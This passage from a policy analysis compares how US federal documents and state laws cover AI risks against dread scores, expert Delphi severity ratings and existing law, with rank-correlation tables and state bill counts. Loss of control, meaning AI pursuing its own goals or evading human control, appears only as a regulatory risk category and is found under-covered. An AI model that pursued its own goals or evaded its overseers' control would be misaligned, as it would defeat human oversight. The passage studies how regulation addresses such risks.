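AGORA also leaves out most general statutes, even when they apply to AI. An employer that rejects women because of biased software may break a civil rights law that never mentions software. The same problem affects Hung and colleagues' comparison of industries. Finance and health care had the largest gaps between how vulnerable experts considered each industry and how much federal documents covered it, but laws that predate modern AI heavily regulate both. A low count may therefore mean that the law has a gap or that legislators thought existing law was enough.

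The language model's coding adds further errors. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that runs AGORA, reports that the team chose the model after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT team found that the model tends to code a risk as covered wherever a document uses the language of governance. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the model also misinterpreted "governance failure", so the table leaves that risk out, although its 107 detailed treatments are the most of any risk. A systematic check of the coding is still under way, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*. These errors make the difference between 40 and 37 documents meaningless, but they probably don't explain the difference between 73 and 2.

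A score of 3 requires clear procedures but not fines, inspectors or any evidence of enforcement, so it is a weak measure of strictness.

### Ranking the risks by dread

Testing the dread prediction requires a dread score for each of the ten risks. Nobody has measured these, but most of the risks resemble a harm that was given an illustrative score earlier. Weapons get the bioweapon's score of 6.6, and AI pursuing its own goals gets the 6.4 for loss of control. Dangerous capabilities cover both, so they get 6.5, midway between the two. Overreliance gets the 4.4 for a suicide after talking to a chatbot, and fraud gets the 4.2 for sexual deepfakes, which MIT's list puts in that category. Inequality gets the score for job loss, discrimination the score for biased hiring, and environmental harm the score for data centres. The scores for security weaknesses (3.6) and the devaluation of human effort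 (3.0) are new guesses.

| Risk | Illustrative dread score | Expected rank | Actual rank by detailed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 6.6 | 1 | 3 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 6.5 | 2 | 4 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 6.4 | 3 | 7 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 4.4 | 4 | 6 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 4.2 | 5 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 3.8 | 6 | 8 |
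| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 3.6 | 7 | 1 |
| Unfair discrimination | 3.4 | 8 | 5 |
| Environmental harm | 3.2 | 9 | 9 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 3.0 | 10 | 10 |

Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With n risks and a difference of d between each risk's two ranks, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here the squared differences add up to 86, so ρ = 1 − 516/990 = 0.48. With only ten risks, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance. The agreement also comes entirely from environmental harm and the devaluation of human effort, at the bottom of the table. Without them, the correlation is −0.02.

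Ranking the risks by how deeply the documents cover them instead gives a correlation of 0.65, which fits the dread prediction better. Security weaknesses fall from first to seventh, because most documents that mention them do so briefly. But dropping the bottom two risks still cuts the correlation to 0.31. Swapping the figures for fraud and weapons, in case the study mislabelled them, raises the original correlation only to 0.53.

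Weapons fit the prediction reasonably well, ranking high on both measures. Dread may not be the reason, though. Defence is the federal government's job, and 415 of the 684 documents mention national security. Federal officials would have written about AI weapons even if the public had been calm about them.

The dread prediction fails most clearly for loss of control, which is close to the top of the dread scale, yet only ten documents treat AI pursuing its own goals in detail. The count may be a little too low, because documents about misaligned systems that could cause mass harm may have been counted under dangerous capabilities instead. The count also covers six years, and loss of control got little public attention before the extinction statement of 2023. Even so, if dread predicted regulation, loss of control would not rank below discrimination and fraud.

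Socioeconomic and environmental harms get little coverage, as the dread prediction would suggest. Discrimination is an exception. Its dread score is among the lowest, but more than five times as many documents cover it in detail as cover inequality and worse jobs. The true figure may be higher, because MIT's list has a separate category for AI that works less well for some groups, which 32 documents cover in detail.

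### Whether existing law explains the pattern

Hung and colleagues think that risks get more attention when they match an established regulatory category, such as privacy or system security, because officials can then use existing definitions, agencies and procedures. This would explain why discrimination and fraud, which were illegal long before AI, get more attention than loss of control, since no older statute deals with machines that evade human control. State legislators likewise found it easier to extend existing laws on intimate images than to write new ones on hiring software.

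Environmental harm fits this explanation poorly. The United States has had detailed pollution law since 1970, but only two of the 684 documents treat AI's environmental harm in detail. Hung and colleagues suggest that officials sometimes write little to avoid overlapping with existing rules. If so, an established legal category can lead to either more AI documents or fewer, and the explanation can't predict which without another factor.

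They also point out that socioeconomic harms raise questions about who should gain and lose, and that it is hard to agree on the answers. More generally, coverage is thin where harm is indirect or cumulative and nobody is clearly responsible for it. This resembles the political explanation for why laws on job loss stall, and it also applies to AI's environmental harm.

A smaller count had a very different result for loss of control. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies from around the world on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific provisions with some means of enforcement. Of eight broad categories of risk, alignment and control had the highest average score, at 1.04, and economic risks had the lowest, at 0.30.

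The choice of documents explains much of the disagreement over loss of control. Franklin chose documents partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI and included AI companies' own safety policies. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, well above the EU AI Act's 1.3. One person's scores for 21 documents are also weaker evidence than the results of even an imperfect method applied to hundreds.

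Franklin's explanation, which is close to that of Hung and colleagues, is that documents cover the risks their writers already have the tools to deal with. AI companies already test their models, so they write about testing. They have neither the tools nor much incentive to write binding rules about unemployment or their own market power. Only 2 percent of the scores for broad categories reached 3, and almost all of those came from the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. The policies that cover loss of control in the most detail may therefore be ones that nobody outside the company can enforce.

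### What experts consider most severe

Perhaps legislators pay attention to the risks that experts consider most severe, regardless of how frightening those risks are. A Delphi study can help test this. Researchers ask experts the same questions several times and show them the group's anonymous answers between rounds, so they can revise their own.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so each risk had 34 to 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once assuming no new precautions and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions.

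The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody takes new precautions. The last column adds the federal document counts.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with precautions | Detailed federal documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 40 |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 41 |
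| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 48 |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 1 |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 25 |

By these estimates, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 without new precautions. If those risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be more than 90 percent likely. But Saeri and colleagues note that the catastrophes are probably correlated and that they didn't ask about the combined probability.

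"Catastrophic" includes over a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, which need not kill anyone. People who specialise in AI risk are likely to be more worried than most, and some volunteered for the panel. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The ranking is more useful than the percentages, although the top five are almost tied.

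Federal attention only partly matches this ranking. Between 40 and 48 documents cover each of weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition in detail, but only one covers the concentration of power in detail. Experts gave inequality and environmental harm each at least an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions, yet only seven documents cover inequality in detail and two cover environmental harm.

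Dread predicts federal attention to these three neglected risks better than expert judgement does, because power, inequality and pollution rarely frighten people the way a weapon does. The influence of organised interests predicts it equally well, since stricter rules on any of the three would cost large companies money. Neither dread nor expert judgement explains the neglect of loss of control, which experts give about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without new precautions.

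The experts' worries didn't fully match their severity ratings either. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to pick the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance and unsafe use came eighth, although it ranked only 20th for severity. This category includes emotional dependence on chatbots, and the first round took place soon after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, so news of teenagers' deaths may have influenced specialists as well as legislators. However, the two rankings come from different groups of respondents, because everyone answered the question about concern but not everyone rated the severity of each risk.

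### What the states have enacted

State totals measure law more closely, because researchers can count the bills that governors signed. By 1 July 2026, states had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 laws on data centres that year, according to Brennen. By the same date in 2025, the figures were 121 and 27, and they rose to 159 and 37 by the end of the year. If the second half of 2026 adds laws in the same proportion as in 2025, the year will end with about 143 AI laws and 38 on data centres.

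That projection is rough, partly because California usually acts late in the year. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a December overview from a technology trade association, mentions several bills that California enacted on chatbots and digital replicas but gives no national total.

Totals also depend on what counts as an AI law. For 2025, MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counted 144 AI laws, 15 fewer than Brennen. MultiState's tracking includes study committees, school funding and self-driving cars, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Totals like these show little about any particular harm, so the table gives counts by subject where they have been published. The deepfake figure is MultiState's and the others are Brennen's.

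| Subject | Class of harm | Laws in 2025 | Laws in 2026, to 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Identifiable victims | 67 | No separate count |
| Companion chatbots | Identifiable victims | 2 | 14 |
| Health insurers' use of AI | Diffuse | No separate count | At least 6 |
| Data centres | Diffuse, but often local | 37 | 28 |
| Safety frameworks for the most advanced models | Catastrophic | 2 | 0 (Illinois followed on 6 July) |

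Deepfakes, including non-sexual ones, account for nearly half of MultiState's total for 2025. Far fewer laws address catastrophic harm. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted oversight laws for the most advanced models by October. Fewer laws may not mean less regulation, because most of the leading American AI companies are in California and one state's rules can affect them all. Even so, three states is a small number for the harms that score highest on dread.

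States regulated diffuse harms more than the collapse of Colorado's law would suggest. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, but an expansion of narrower consumer protection. Iowa and Washington, which different parties control, both restricted health insurers' use of AI. Connecticut and Nebraska regulated software that sets prices automatically. Patients know when an insurer refuses to pay, so this harm is easier to notice than the harm in an unsuccessful job application. Each law also affects only one industry, so it has fewer organised opponents.

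The data-centre figures count laws that subsidise data centres together with laws that restrict them. For about 15 years, state laws on data centres did little except give them tax breaks. In 2026 Washington and Maine cut back such breaks, Idaho limited where data centres can buy cooling water, and Oklahoma required electricity companies to charge large customers for the costs they cause.

Only 28 of the 144 state AI laws in MultiState's count for 2025 placed requirements on the private sector, and most of those applied to particular industries or uses. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) used an earlier MultiState total of 136 and found that 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies.

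Comparing bills with laws helps show at what stage attempts to regulate diffuse harms fail. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) reports that 11.7 percent of state AI bills in 2025 were about automated decisions or high-risk systems and another 9.6 percent were about employment, compared with 3.8 percent about chatbots and 2.9 percent about the most advanced models. Not every employment bill concerns bias, but legislators were clearly interested in automated decisions and employment. Most of the bills on these two subjects failed after they reached the agenda, which fits organised opposition better than public indifference.

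The largest group of bills had little to do with fear. AEI's *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* found that 20 percent of the bills in 2025 dealt with how government agencies buy, use and oversee AI. New York legislators introduced 30 of them, but few became law.

Even chatbot bills were not much more likely than other bills to pass once introduced. By July 2026, states had enacted 14 out of more than 100, or under 14 percent. MultiState puts the average for all state bills at under 15 percent, and about 12 percent of AI bills passed in 2025. Some legislatures were still in session in July, so the final rate for chatbot bills may be higher. Still, the named victims seem to have done much more to get chatbot bills introduced in many states than to help any one bill pass.
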